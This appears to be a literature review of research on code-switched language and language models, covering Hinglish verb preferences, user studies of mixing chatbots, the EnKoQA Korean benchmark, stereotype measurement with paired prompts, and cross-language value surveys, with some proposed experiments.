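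Fourteen native Hindi speakers fluent in English saw pairs of short Hindi sentences that differed only in the verb, and rated their preference on a seven-point scale. They clearly preferred the Hindi verb in 13 of the 30 pairs, including the one for "tear", and the English verb in three, including "kiss". They had no clear preference in 12 pairs, including "change". In the remaining two, including "imagine", the ratings formed separate clusters, perhaps because groups of speakers have different habits.

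Choudhary and colleagues then measured the preferences of seven base models. They used perplexity, which is lower the more probable a sentence is according to the model. For each pair of sentences, they calculated

perplexity ratio = perplexity with the Hindi verb ÷ perplexity with the English verb

The lower the ratio, the more the model favours the Hindi verb. The researchers calculated the ratio for five sentence patterns, each in three spellings, and classed each verb as Hindi-preferred, English-preferred or mixable by a majority vote of the 15 results.

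The models agreed with the human classification on 20% to 40% of the verbs. Random guessing scored 27%, and no model's score was statistically significantly different from that. Calling every verb mixable would have scored 47% (14 of 30), higher than any model. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The five Llama and Gemma models chose the Hindi verb in 23 to 26 of the 30 pairs, while Sarvam-1, the only model trained from scratch on a substantial amount of Indian-language text, chose the English verb in 20.

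This is indirect evidence about chatbots, because a chatbot might write natural Hinglish even if its base model assigns odd probabilities to isolated sentences. The human ratings were also an uncertain standard, since the 14 raters agreed only moderately. Choudhary and colleagues used some of these ratings to train a classifier on the models' perplexity ratios. The best version, based on Sarvam-1, reached an F1 score of 0.81, but the method worked less well with other models.

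They also cite Kodali and colleagues (2025), who found that formulas such as the Code-Mixing Index poorly predicted how acceptable people found a Hinglish sentence. A chatbot that exactly matched a user's score on the index could therefore still sound wrong to her.

Choudhary and colleagues surveyed 32 people before the main experiment and found that they liked Devanagari and casual Latin spelling about equally. They disliked formal transliteration, which writes "wo naach rahe hain" ("they are dancing") as "vo naacha rahe hain". The researchers did not ask which script people want back when they have typed in Latin letters themselves, but the results suggest that people can dislike an answer in Latin letters for its spelling alone.

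An early version of ChatGPT had trouble writing code-switched text. In 2023, Yong and colleagues asked it to write sentences mixing English with each of six languages of South East Asia, and it was worst at mixing phrases and clauses in Taglish. When they asked for a conversation between two bilingual speakers, it sometimes had one person speak only English and the other reply only in Vietnamese. Yong and colleagues considered this pattern uncommon, though people in some families do talk that way.

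### Hindi-English chatbots with human help

The benchmarks rest on the assumption that users want answers in their own mixture of languages. Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* Their 91 participants in India chatted with different bots and rated how human-like each one was and how well it conversed. One bot wrote only English, and another always mixed Hindi and English. A third "nudged" by adding a little Hindi, and kept mixing only if the user did too.

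Participants rated the mixing bots above the English-only one. The best predictor of a person's ratings was how well they said they knew the two languages. People fluent in both also tended to mix in return, and they rated the mixing bots more favourably than people who did not. When participants felt the bot was responding to their own mixing, they judged its mixing more natural.

Bawa and colleagues describe constant mixing as a high-risk, high-gain policy. Nudging earned slightly lower ratings, but they varied less from person to person. Bawa and colleagues recommend nudging when the designer doesn't know how fluent users are or what they think of mixing. Some bilingual people regard mixed writing as improper. Ruuh, an earlier Microsoft chatbot for India, mixed languages whether or not the user welcomed it.

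Trained people operated these bots because the software of the time could not precisely control how much it mixed Hindi and English. The results therefore show how people react to competent mixing, which models may not provide. The study also compared the bots with one that wrote only English, so it can't show whether people would prefer a mixture to plain Hindi. Some participants may have simply enjoyed the novelty of a chatbot that wrote Hinglish.

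Oh and colleagues cite this study and work by Choi, Lee and Lee (2023) as evidence that users who mix languages expect a system to handle mixed messages appropriately. That is a weaker demand than wanting a mixed reply, since a user could be happy with a chatbot that understood her Hinglish and answered in plain Hindi.

### A Spanish-English chatbot that gives directions

*Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (Geckt, Fricke and Wintner, 2025) tested different kinds of code-switching while people worked with a bot on a Map Task, in which one partner describes a route on a map and the other tries to reproduce it. The bot ran on GPT-4, and each participant did four maps, twice giving directions and twice following them. The researchers recruited 50 people for each of nine versions of the bot. All reported being fluent in Spanish and living in the United States, but about 69%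 considered Spanish their second or weaker language.

In the first experiment, the bot switched languages only between messages. One version always answered in the language of the user's last message, and another in the other language. A third switched languages at random half the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, enjoyment averaged 70.0 with the random bot and 83.6 with a bot that GPT-4 ran without interference. People also found it harder to communicate with the random bot (43.5 against 29.8).

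Strict mirroring brought no measurable benefit, probably because GPT-4 already tended to stay in the user's language. More surprisingly, the contrary bot did no significant harm. Geckt and colleagues suggest that users may have seen it as polite, since when a user switched to Spanish to accommodate the bot, it would switch to English, as if to accommodate her. They admit this is a guess, but the contrary bot was at least predictable, unlike the random one.

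The second experiment put English nouns into Spanish messages. Every Spanish noun has a gender. A fork is *el tenedor* (masculine) and a spoon is *la cuchara* (feminine). When bilinguals use an English noun in a Spanish sentence, they often put the masculine *el* before it whatever the gender of the Spanish word. "El spoon" is common, "la spoon" is possible but rarer, and "la fork" fits neither this habit nor the gender of *tenedor*.

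| What the bot wrote | Example | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish only | el tenedor, la cuchara | 86.0 |
| Feminine nouns in English, with a masculine article | el spoon | 84.1 |
| All nouns in English, with the Spanish word's article | el fork, la spoon | 77.9 |
| Masculine nouns in English, with a feminine article | la fork | 74.7 |

The last two versions were significantly less enjoyable than plain Spanish. The "la fork" bot, which differed from the "el spoon" bot only in its choice of article, was also harder to communicate with. By contrast, people who talked to the "el spoon" bot found its instructions easier to understand than plain Spanish ones and reproduced the routes more accurately.

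According to the abstract, random and ungrammatical mixing also made people less successful at the task, but the detailed results are weaker. People who used the random bot or the "la fork" bot were not significantly slower or less accurate than those who used the corresponding unmodified bot, and they did not rate their own success significantly lower. The "la fork" group did rate its success at 67.8, below the "el spoon" group's 75.0.

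The third row of the table is harder to explain, because its mixtures are mostly acceptable. That bot translated nouns of both genders, so it produced about twice as many mixed phrases as the bot in either adjacent row, and people may have found this excessive. Geckt and colleagues note that in recordings of bilingual speakers in Miami, fewer than 6% of utterances contain a switch inside the sentence. A bot that switches in almost every sentence may therefore sound like someone imitating a bilingual speaker.

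Users also copied the bot. Those who talked to the Spanish-only version produced 17 mixed noun phrases in total, compared with 58 in the "la fork" group and over 100 in each of the other two. A few people started writing phrases like "la fork" themselves. So once a bot has begun to mix languages, a user's mixing is weaker evidence of what she originally wanted.

### When to mirror

These studies support mirroring when the user is fluent in both languages and has already mixed them, and when the bot switches in the ways people like her do. Mirroring is likely to annoy users when the switches are random, ungrammatical or too frequent, or when the user is not comfortable in one of the languages. A bot that starts mixing because of a user's name rather than anything she wrote also risks stereotyping her. None of the studies tested mirroring in a conversation about something like a boyfriend,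 where users might care much more about the advice than the style.

A company can add a mixed register to an assistant without changing how it works out its answers. *Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (Hazarika, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at TIFIN India, a financial technology firm. For a question such as "mera equity exposure kitna hai?" ("how much is my equity exposure?"), a small program first labels the language as Hinglish. A language model rewrites the question in standard English and picks a financial tool to answer it, and another model writes the result in Hinglish.

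The company reports that engagement improved in a trial with over 500 users. But many of them may have struggled with the English version, so the trial is weak evidence of what people who are comfortable in both languages prefer.

The design suits a question about a share portfolio, because the answer is the same in any language. For the boyfriend query, the rewriting step could narrow *gharwale* to "parents" before the system generates any advice. The model that writes the answer also receives only a label for the user's language. Both versions of the query would presumably get the label "Hinglish", despite their opposite grammars.

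## Question-answering tests of cultural knowledge

A system such as TIFIN India's discards the user's original words when it rewrites a question in English, but the answer to a question about a Korean festival may depend on those words. *Can Code-Switched Texts Activate a Knowledge Switch in LLMs?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models answered English questions about Korea better when the nouns were in Korean. It concluded that the Korean words "activate" knowledge that a model associates with Korean, especially on subjects closely tied to Korea.

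Question-answering tests of cultural knowledge measure whether a model knows facts about a culture. A model can know what Koreans eat on a certain holiday without assuming anything about a daughter's duties to her parents.

### How EnKoQA works

The test, EnKoQA, has 2,372 multiple-choice questions from two Korean benchmarks, CLIcK and HAE-RAE, which drew on official exams, textbooks and websites. GPT-3.5 translated each question and its options into English, and people checked the translations. GPT-3.5 then replaced some English nouns and noun phrases with the Korean originals, producing eight versions of each question with different amounts of Korean. Two native Korean speakers fluent in English chose the most natural version that kept English as the matrix language.

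Two other versions were entirely in Korean, the original and one that GPT-3.5 translated back from the English version. The retranslated version imitates what a developer would get by running an English test through a translation program.

Kim and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. This table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4o answered correctly in each subject, according to the May 2025 version of the paper.

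| Subject | Questions | English | English with Korean nouns | Original Korean | Retranslated Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 606 | 60.4 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 56.4 |
| History | 468 | 62.0 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 63.0 |
| Law | 435 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 58.6 | 48.7 |
| Geography | 281 | 66.2 | 69.0 | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Tradition | 222 | 74.3 | 85.1 | 85.6 | 75.2 |
| General knowledge | 176 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
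| Politics | 84 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| Economy | 59 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| Popular culture | 41 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 92.7 |

The Korean nouns helped most in history and tradition, where GPT-4o gained 13 and 11 points respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made similar gains. The history score of Solar, a model from the Korean company Upstage, rose from 40% to 63%.

The other five models gained much less or nothing. In history and tradition, none of them improved by more than four points, and GPT-3.5 did worse on both. Averaged over the nine subjects, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher on mixed questions than on English ones (54.3% against 53.8%), but that average gives the 41 questions on popular culture as much weight as the 606 on society. When every question counts equally, GPT-3.5 scored lower on mixed questions than on English ones (about 45% against 47%).

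### Finding facts and using them

Kim and colleagues also split the task into two steps. In "knowledge identification", a model listed the facts it would need to answer a question. In "knowledge leveraging", the model received its own list and used it to choose an answer.

Four Korean graduate students compared 160 pairs of lists. Each pair had one list from the English version of a question and one from the mixed version. For questions about history and tradition, the students more often preferred the list from the mixed version. For questions about law, they often judged the two lists equal. They saw the lists in random order, but Korean words in a list may have revealed which version it came from.

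GPT-4o also judged a larger set of lists. In history, it chose the list from the mixed question in 82% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model that wrote the lists. But when it scored each list separately for accuracy and helpfulness, the two kinds scored nearly the same. Its agreement with the students also varied widely, and for Solar's lists on tradition it was slightly worse than chance (Cohen's kappa of −0.09). GPT-4o's preference is therefore weak evidence that the lists from mixed questions are better.

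In the second step, all eight models had a higher average score with mixed questions than with English ones. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with mixed questions and 71.5% with English ones, but part of this gap may have had little to do with knowledge. GPT-4o answered "none of the above" to 99 English questions and only eight mixed ones, although the prompt said that one of the options was correct. Kim and colleagues attributed five of those 99 answers to invented facts and the rest to a failure to follow instructions.

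Mistranslated options might have had the same effect. One geography question includes the option 대류성 강수, "convective rainfall". The English version mistranslates this as heavy rainfall often occurring "in Daeryuseong", treating *daeryuseong*, the Korean word for "convective", as a place name. The mixed version keeps the Korean phrase and so avoids the mistake.

### What the name of a festival adds

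One question in the tradition category is about foreigners who want to celebrate the first full moon of the lunar year as Koreans do. The task is to pick which of four activities is not part of the celebration. The options are eating five-grain rice, having a drink that is supposed to improve hearing, eating food made with two herbs to cope with the heat, and eating nuts in the hope of avoiding skin disease. The correct answer is the food made with herbs.

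The mixed version uses the Korean names for the festival, 정월대보름 (*jeongwol daeboreum*), and the drink, 귀밝이술 (*gwibalgisul*). Solar identified the festival, linked it to the rice, the drink and the nuts, and chose the correct answer.

In the English version, the festival is only "the first full moon of the lunar year" and the drink is an "ear-brightening potion". Solar mistook the festival for Dano, a different Korean holiday, and wrongly chose the nuts.

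The English phrase gives the festival's date but not its name. A Korean article about the festival's food would normally use the name, so a model trained on such articles can connect the name directly with the customs. With only the date, the model must first identify the festival. "Ear-brightening potion" is even less helpful, because few people writing about Korea would use that phrase. The English version also translates motherwort, one of the herbs, as "dried hydrangea", which could confuse even someone who knew the festival well.

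Solar's list of facts for the mixed question was not very accurate. It described the five-grain rice as a rice cake and mistranslated the herbs as perilla and mugwort. A correct answer required only identifying which activities went with the festival.

### Exact names or a Korean frame?

The Korean words may therefore have helped simply because they named things more exactly. An English-speaking historian of Korea would also find the question easier if it gave the festival's name. If this explains the whole improvement, EnKoQA has little bearing on the boyfriend query, because *mummy papa* and *kaise bataun* do not name anything that English describes only vaguely.

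GPT-4o's scores in history and tradition support this explanation. It scored only about one point higher on the retranslated questions, which were entirely in Korean, than on the English ones. But when the English questions kept the original Korean nouns, it scored within two points of its result on the original Korean questions. Keeping the original terms seems to have mattered much more for GPT-4o than the amount of Korean.

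The same pattern may explain an apparent conflict with the results of Mohamed and colleagues, who found that models did worse when English questions contained foreign nouns. Their questions came from English benchmarks, so the foreign nouns were translations. In EnKoQA, the English nouns were translated from Korean. In both studies, models did better on the version closer to the original text, although the models' stronger English could explain Mohamed and colleagues' results equally well.

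Kim and colleagues warn that models may have seen the Korean questions during training, since the exams are online. If so, the original wording kept in a mixed question might also help a model recall the answer.

The improvement probably did not come from a hint that the question is about Korea. The prompt for the mixed questions already includes that information, and the English version of the festival question mentions Korean culture and traditions.

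Still, exact naming does not fully explain the scores. Solar scored 58% on the retranslated history questions and only 40% on the English ones. Retranslation may have restored some Korean names, but Solar may also have learned more Korean history in Korean than in English.

Gemma 2 9B's responses to a law question from EnKoQA look more like a change of cultural frame. In the question, three 17-year-olds sign a contract to buy an expensive laptop, one without a parent's consent and one with a forged consent form. The mixed version uses Korean for ordinary words such as "contract", "parents" and "minor". When the model listed the relevant facts for this version, it cited South Korea's Civil Act and treated people under 19 as minors, as Korean law does. For the English version, it wrote that minors in most jurisdictions are typically under 18.

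"Contract" is not a vague translation of its Korean equivalent, so greater precision does not obviously explain the change. The Korean frame also did not improve the answer, since Gemma misstated other parts of the Korean rules and chose the same wrong option both times. A model can therefore refer to the right country's law without knowing it well enough to advise anybody.

*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) gives an example in which the names stay the same, using a CLIcK question about why so many people travel between Seoul and the surrounding province, Gyeonggi-do, every day. When Llama 3.1 70B received the question in English with no further instructions, it answered in all three runs that the two places are close. When it had to reason in Korean before replying in English, it correctly answered that people travel for work and study. The researchers chose this one example to illustrate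 their method, and reasoning entirely in Korean is a much larger change than adding a few Korean nouns to a question.

### A control that would separate the explanations

Many words that people insert from another language are ordinary words that don't refer to anything cultural. *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025) lists reasons Koreans practising English use Korean words. One learner mentions eating 떡국 (rice-cake soup) and performing 제사 (ancestral rites), which are Korean customs. Another asks for the English word for 사춘기, which means "puberty". A good control would therefore test names of cultural things and ordinary words separately.

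The festival question could provide such a control. The following versions are constructed examples, and each would come with the same four activities, correctly translated into English.

| Version of the question | What a higher score than on the plain description would suggest |
|---|---|
| Foreigners are celebrating the first full moon of the lunar year. Which activity is not part of the experience? | (This is the plain description) |
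| Foreigners are celebrating Jeongwol Daeboreum. Which activity is not part of the experience? | An exact name helps, even in Latin letters |
| Foreigners are celebrating 정월대보름. Which activity is not part of the experience? | An exact name helps in Korean script |
| 외국인 are celebrating the first full moon of the lunar year. Which activity is not part of the 체험? | Ordinary Korean words help, even without the festival's name |

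The Korean words in the last row mean "foreigners" and "experience". If these words improved the answers over many such questions, exact naming could not be the reason. If only the festival's name helped, Kim and colleagues' results would mostly reflect precise vocabulary. A higher score with the name in Korean script than in Latin letters would suggest that the model connects the facts with the Korean spelling in particular.

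Kim and colleagues compared questions with different proportions of Korean and reported no clear relationship between that proportion and accuracy. GPT-4o's score on tradition questions rose from 72% when 20–30% of a question was Korean to 93% when 50–60% was, but its score on history questions fell from 78% at 30–40% Korean to 63% at 60–70%. Each group contained different questions, so these figures don't measure the effect of adding more Korean to the same question.

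### Advice questions that don't name a culture

All of EnKoQA's questions are about Korea, so a model should use Korean knowledge to answer them. Questions about sleep or exercise don't call for that knowledge. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 questions of this more general kind after analysing English messages in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The questions ask, for example, for a plan for better sleep, a week of meatless meals or advice on investing retirement savings.

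Jain and Chopra used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate the questions into Hindi, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Five small or medium-sized models then answered every question ten times in each language, including English. Gemini translated the answers into English, and another model judged which of six cultures each answer most likely reflected. The judge considered tone, idioms, references to family and religion, and whether the advice stressed independence or duty.

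The judge matched most answers to the culture associated with the language of the question. Every answer was in English by the time the judge read it, which suggests that the language of the question influenced the content of the answers and not only their wording.

The judge may have had clues from outside the answer, though. It received the question along with the answer, and Jain and Chopra do not say which language the question was in at that stage. If the question was still in Hindi, the judge could have chosen "Indian" without finding anything Indian in the answer. The judge also had to choose one of the six cultures even for a workout plan that could have come from anywhere. Showing it only the translated answers and allowing "no particular culture" would have been a stricter test.

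One of the supposedly neutral questions also contains a cultural clue. It mentions a house that costs "75lacks", a misspelling of the Indian unit *lakh*, which means 100,000. It would be sensible to assume an Indian buyer whatever language the question was asked in.

Jain and Chopra also translated over 750 questions from CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different countries, and gave them to Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy varied with the language far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.00000001), while adding different random strings to the questions made no significant difference (p = 0.80). But the random strings don't rule out the possibility that Qwen understands some languages better than others. A test of whether Hindi improves access to facts about India in particular could calculate

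(Hindi score − English score on questions about India) − (Hindi score − English score on questions about other countries)

If Qwen is worse at Hindi in general, both differences should be negative by about the same amount and the result should be near zero. A clearly positive result would indicate that Hindi has an advantage specific to Indian subjects.

Jain and Chopra did not test questions that mix languages, so it is only an inference that such questions would have a similar effect. A Hinglish request for a meal plan might get the same food as a Hindi request, the same food as an English one, or something in between. Jain and Chopra's system prompt also told each model which language to answer in, so both the instruction and the question's language may have affected the content. With a mixed question, an experimenter could keep the answer in English and change only the question.

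### Default foods, laws and currencies

None of these studies measured how often a model assumes Indian food, Mexican law or Philippine pesos when a user writes in Hinglish, Spanglish or Taglish without naming a country. The closest test is IndQA. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes how experts wrote its questions about Indian culture, along with ideal answers and criteria for grading a model's answers. IndQA has 2,278 questions, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI develops IndQA to improve AI reasoning across India’s languages*. India TV reports that the experts wrote them directly in 12 languages, including Hinglish, and that the subjects include food, law and religion.

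IndQA tests what a model knows when a question is about India, but not whether the model assumes India when the question doesn't specify a country. Its Hinglish questions also differ from its Hindi and English ones. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages* reports that OpenAI warned against using the test to rank languages for this reason. A lower score in Hinglish than in English could mean only that the Hinglish questions were harder.

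A test of default references could use everyday requests such as these constructed ones:

> How much should I spend on a birthday present for a friend?

> Friend ke birthday present par kitna kharch karna chahiye?

Both questions ask roughly how much to spend on a friend's birthday present, and neither mentions a country, a currency or a festival. An experimenter could ask each question many times, with instructions to answer in English, and count how often the answers use rupees. Adding a plain Hindi version would show whether the English words in the Hinglish question made any difference.

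If more of the Hinglish answers used rupees, that would show that mixing the languages had changed the model's assumption about the user's country. The assumption could still be wrong, since the writer could be the nurse in New Jersey. A model could avoid the problem by asking where the user lives or by suggesting a share of her usual weekly spending instead of a sum of money.

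## Paired-prompt experiments on stereotypes and values

In a paired-prompt experiment, researchers compare a model's answers to two prompts with the same meaning, only one of which mixes languages. The comparison can reveal effects that a user would struggle to notice. For example, a model might write her a less warm reference letter because she asked in Hinglish, and she would never see the letter it would have written for the same request in plain English. She could more easily notice and correct a wrong assumption that she pays in rupees.

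### Hinglish and Spanglish against a single language

Ducel, Névéol and colleagues (2026), in *Code-switching as a Bias Indicator in LLMs*, used paired prompts to look for racist and xenophobic bias. They treated code-switching as a possible sign of ethnicity, since a message in Spanglish suggests a Hispanic writer even if she never mentions her background. They prompted three popular language models in Hinglish and Spanglish, as well as with monolingual prompts, and collected over 84,000 pairs of texts.

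There were too many pairs to read closely, so the researchers sorted them with a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. The tree used lists of stereotypes, resources that record how word meanings are related, programs that tag parts of speech, and classifiers that rate how positive a text sounds.

An invented pair shows what such tools can catch:

> Write one sentence about a new neighbour.

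> Ek new neighbour ke baare mein ek sentence likho.

Suppose the English prompt produces a cheerful engineer who lends people his tools, and the Hinglish prompt produces a cheerful shopkeeper whose house always smells of curry. Part-of-speech tagging identifies the nouns and adjectives to compare, and a semantic resource shows that "engineer" and "shopkeeper" differ in meaning. A sentiment classifier would probably rate both sentences as positive, so only a list of stereotypes about Indians would flag the shopkeeper. If the Hinglish prompt had produced a rude engineer instead, the sentiment classifier would have detected the difference, but the list would not.

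Ducel and colleagues found that about 50% of their pairs, or about 42,000, differed in meaning. About 25% could harm the Indian or Hispanic community.

*Stereotypical biases (a view from NLP)* (Fort, 2026) distinguishes "representational harm", which is portraying a group unfavourably or ignoring it, from "allocational harm", which is unfairly denying its members something such as credit or a job. In Fort's example, the belief that women are bad with computers is representational, and a refusal to hire Marie as a programmer is allocational. A pair of generated texts can directly show only representational harm. The shopkeeper sentence does not deny anyone a job, but a company that used the same model to screen job applications might have reason to worry about it.

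In a summary for a French conference, Ducel and colleagues conclude that language models spread bias and harm communities already facing discrimination. A 25% rate of *potential* harm cannot support that claim by itself, because the rate depends on how well a program recognises stereotypes. Even people find this hard. Fort reports that when volunteers sorted French sentences by type of bias, their agreement score was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

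### How much would the answers differ anyway?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an engineer one time and a teacher the next. To interpret the 50%, one needs to know how often two answers to the *same* prompt differ in meaning. The part of the difference that comes from mixing is roughly

excess = difference between mixed and unmixed − average of (difference within mixed, difference within unmixed)

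Suppose repeated answers differ in 46% of pairs for the Hinglish prompts and 42% for the English ones. The excess over their average is then 50 − 44 = 6 percentage points. If repeated answers never differed, the excess would be the full 50. The headline figures don't include this baseline, so the effect of mixing languages could be large or small.

The 25% of pairs in which the Hinglish text was more harmful also needs to be compared with the share in which the English text was more harmful. If that share was 5%, the models treated Hinglish writers worse. If it was also 25%, the models produced a lot of unpleasant writing but did not single out people who mix languages.

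Comparing whole collections of texts would avoid some of this trouble. Fort describes French texts that models wrote from prompts that didn't specify the person's gender. Masculine forms were about twice as common as feminine ones, and that proportion is evidence of bias even though no single masculine text is. An experimenter could similarly count how often the neighbour is a shopkeeper in each language's texts. If the share were 12% in English and 30% in Hinglish over thousands of texts, chance could not explain the gap.

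A real difference may still be harmless. A Hinglish request for a story about a family festival might produce Diwali where the English one produces Christmas. Many Hindi speakers would be pleased, but a Muslim or Christian writer from Delhi might not be, particularly if it happened every time. A program that compares meanings would count the change of festival as a difference in both cases, with no information about which writer had asked.

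### Hinting at a background and naming it

Mixing languages only hints at who the writer is. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) compares how such hints and explicit statements of identity affect four models that label sentences as hateful or not. It starts with unmarked sentences such as "Let's go eat food today", then either adds a phrase giving the speaker's ethnicity or introduces features of a dialect, including code-mixed text. The dialect features changed more of the models' labels than the stated ethnicity did.

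Adding dialect changes the words the model has to classify, whereas adding a phrase about the writer's identity leaves the original sentence intact. Some of the changed labels may therefore be misreadings, so the comparison does not establish that models are more prejudiced about how people write than about who they say they are. Rewording the sentences to the same extent without suggesting any ethnicity would show how many labels change through misreading alone.

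*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested models on Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that grew up in ethnically mixed groups and takes words from several languages. The models associated Straattaal with people from a migration background and Standard Dutch with people without one. Explicitly naming the language varieties and ethnic groups substantially increased this bias in one of the tests. This doesn't contradict the hate-speech result, because a label can change in either direction, whereas the Dutch experiment measured bias towards a particular association.

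The larger commercial models generally showed stronger implicit associations, perhaps because their training data included more Straattaal and more of what people say about its speakers. If so, models may pick up more stereotypes about mixed language as they get better at understanding it.

The closest to a direct test of stereotypes across Hindi, Hinglish and English is *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), which found that open-source models showed less bias on English prompts than on prompts in Indian languages. The researchers attribute this gap to safety training conducted mainly in English. Hinglish had the lowest bias score, but statistically it grouped with the Indian languages rather than with English. These findings are easiest to reconcile if Hinglish scored lowest among the Indian prompt languages and English scored lower still. In that case, English words in a Hindi sentence would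 bring only part of the benefit of English safety training.

The stereotypes in models' output also change with the language of the prompt. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 models write over 650,000 stories in ten languages, each from a prompt in a single language, and found more than 1,500 statistically significant stereotypes. The harmful ones were usually specific to a language or shared within a cultural region, and tended to target groups that face prejudice locally.

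English text contains stereotypes about Indians, such as the shopkeeper, whereas Hindi text may contain more about castes, religions and regions within India. A Hinglish prompt might elicit either kind. A researcher checking stories against a list of stereotypes about Indians would notice the shopkeeper but miss a thief who belongs to a religious minority. The researcher also couldn't safely attribute a stereotype to one of the two languages. *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2025) describes how training on several languages can make a stereotype expressed in one of them appear in a model's behaviour in another.

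### What surveys in one language have found about values

An answer can be free of stereotypes and still rest on norms the user doesn't share. Researchers measure these norms by giving models the questionnaires that social scientists use to study people's values. No published study seems to have given a model such a questionnaire in Hinglish, Spanglish or Taglish. Existing studies use one language at a time, so they can show how much a model's English and Hindi answers differ, but not how its answer to a mixed-language question would compare with either.

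In March 2026, researchers reported how ten models answered 63 questions from two international value surveys in 11 languages. Some prompts also told the model to take the perspective of a particular culture. Both the language and the named culture changed the answers, but naming the culture brought them closer to the answers of people in that country. Combining the two worked no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. Whatever the prompt, the answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

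Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found less difference between the two methods. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires, one on moral concerns such as loyalty and purity and one on whether actions such as divorce can be justified. Each model answered the questionnaires 20 times in every combination of language (English or Chinese) and assigned nationality (American, Chinese or none). The researchers then measured how closely each model's pattern of ratings matched each human participant's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

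All the models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people, wherever their developers were based. On the questions about justifiable actions, the gap in similarity was 0.30. Using the participants' language raised similarity by 0.042, and assigning the model their nationality raised it by 0.038. On the moral questionnaire, the gains were only 0.017 and 0.014. These effects are statistically very clear but far too small to make a model's values Chinese rather than American.

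The studies disagree about whether naming a culture works better than changing the language, possibly because they tested different languages. English and Chinese are among the languages models perform best in, and a comparison across 11 languages probably includes some they handle less well. Naming the culture in English avoids that weaker performance. The studies also measured similarity differently, so neither supports a general rule for Hindi.

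A country's average can also be a poor target. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese ratings matched individual American participants slightly better than individual Chinese participants. Haslett and colleagues take this as a reminder that values vary widely within a society.

### Does Hindi bring out Indian values?

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas in six languages, including Hindi. Part of the study used a dataset in which speakers of each language had judged the dilemmas. A score of 1 would mean a model always agreed with the majority of those speakers.

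| Language | Average agreement with its own speakers (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

If asking in Hindi led the models to apply Hindi speakers' norms, the Hindi score should have been much higher. The models may have misunderstood the Hindi, or understood it but applied another group's norms. Either way, their answers to Hindi questions were a poor guide to what Hindi speakers think.

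Farid and colleagues found one sign of a distinct frame in the explanations that Qwen 3.5 27B gave for its judgements. The most common kind of reasoning was utilitarian (judging an action by its consequences) in five of the languages, but deontological (judging it by duties and rules) in Hindi. The researchers note that this broadly fits earlier work on the importance of duty in South Asia. But the result comes from one model, and another model classified the explanations. An expert who checked 20 of the Hindi explanations agreed fairly well with its classifications.

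Overall, the models' judgements changed considerably with the language while their reasoning stayed much the same, and the changes did not consistently follow the values of each language's speakers. Haslett and colleagues cite a similar case in which models rated purity higher in Western languages than in Eastern ones, even though low purity ratings are part of what makes models' values look Western. So when a model's advice changes between English and Hindi, the Hindi version does not necessarily reflect Indian values.

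### Five versions of the same question

An experiment on mixed language could build on these methods. The following constructed question asks directly how much parental approval matters.

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| English | Should an adult woman get her parents' permission before moving in with her boyfriend? |
| Hindi | क्या एक वयस्क महिला को अपने प्रेमी के साथ रहने से पहले माता-पिता की अनुमति लेनी चाहिए? |
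| Romanised Hindi | Kya ek vayask mahila ko apne premi ke saath rehne se pehle mata-pita ki anumati leni chahiye? |
| Hinglish | Kya ek adult woman ko apne boyfriend ke saath move in karne se pehle parents ki permission leni chahiye? |
| English with the country named | I live in India. Should an adult woman get her parents' permission before moving in with her boyfriend? |

The model would reply only with a number from 1 ("definitely yes") to 10 ("definitely no"), so a higher score means more weight on the woman's own decision. Asking for only a number keeps the language and register of the reply from affecting the result. The explanation of the scale has to be in the same language as the question, because an English explanation would turn the Hindi version into a mixed prompt.

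The two Hindi versions differ only in script, which may matter. When researchers asked a GPT model to evaluate people by name, writing the same names in a non-Latin script changed the rankings, sometimes roughly reversing them. Comparing the Hinglish version only with the Devanagari version would mix the effect of English words with that of Latin letters. The romanised Hindi version uses the same letters as the Hinglish one, so any difference between those two must come from the words.

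The words differ in meaning as well as language. *Premi* is closer to "lover" than to "boyfriend", so it may make the question sound more disapproving regardless of any assumptions about the parents. Bilingual speakers could avoid this by keeping "boyfriend" in all the versions, since many Hindi speakers use it anyway, or by choosing questions without such words.

Speakers should also write the questions, because models matched speakers' choice of verbs poorly in the test by Choudhary and colleagues. Models are unreliable even at changing the script. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, a Qwen3 model romanised 96 questions, and only 49 passed the quality checks.

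Repeating each version 20 times, as Haslett and colleagues did, would give a usable average. If scores for one version typically vary by about 1 point from run to run, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32, which is small enough to make a gap of 2 points clear but not a gap of 0.3. More runs would reduce this error but not the effect of odd wording in a single question, so the experiment would also need dozens of questions on different norms.

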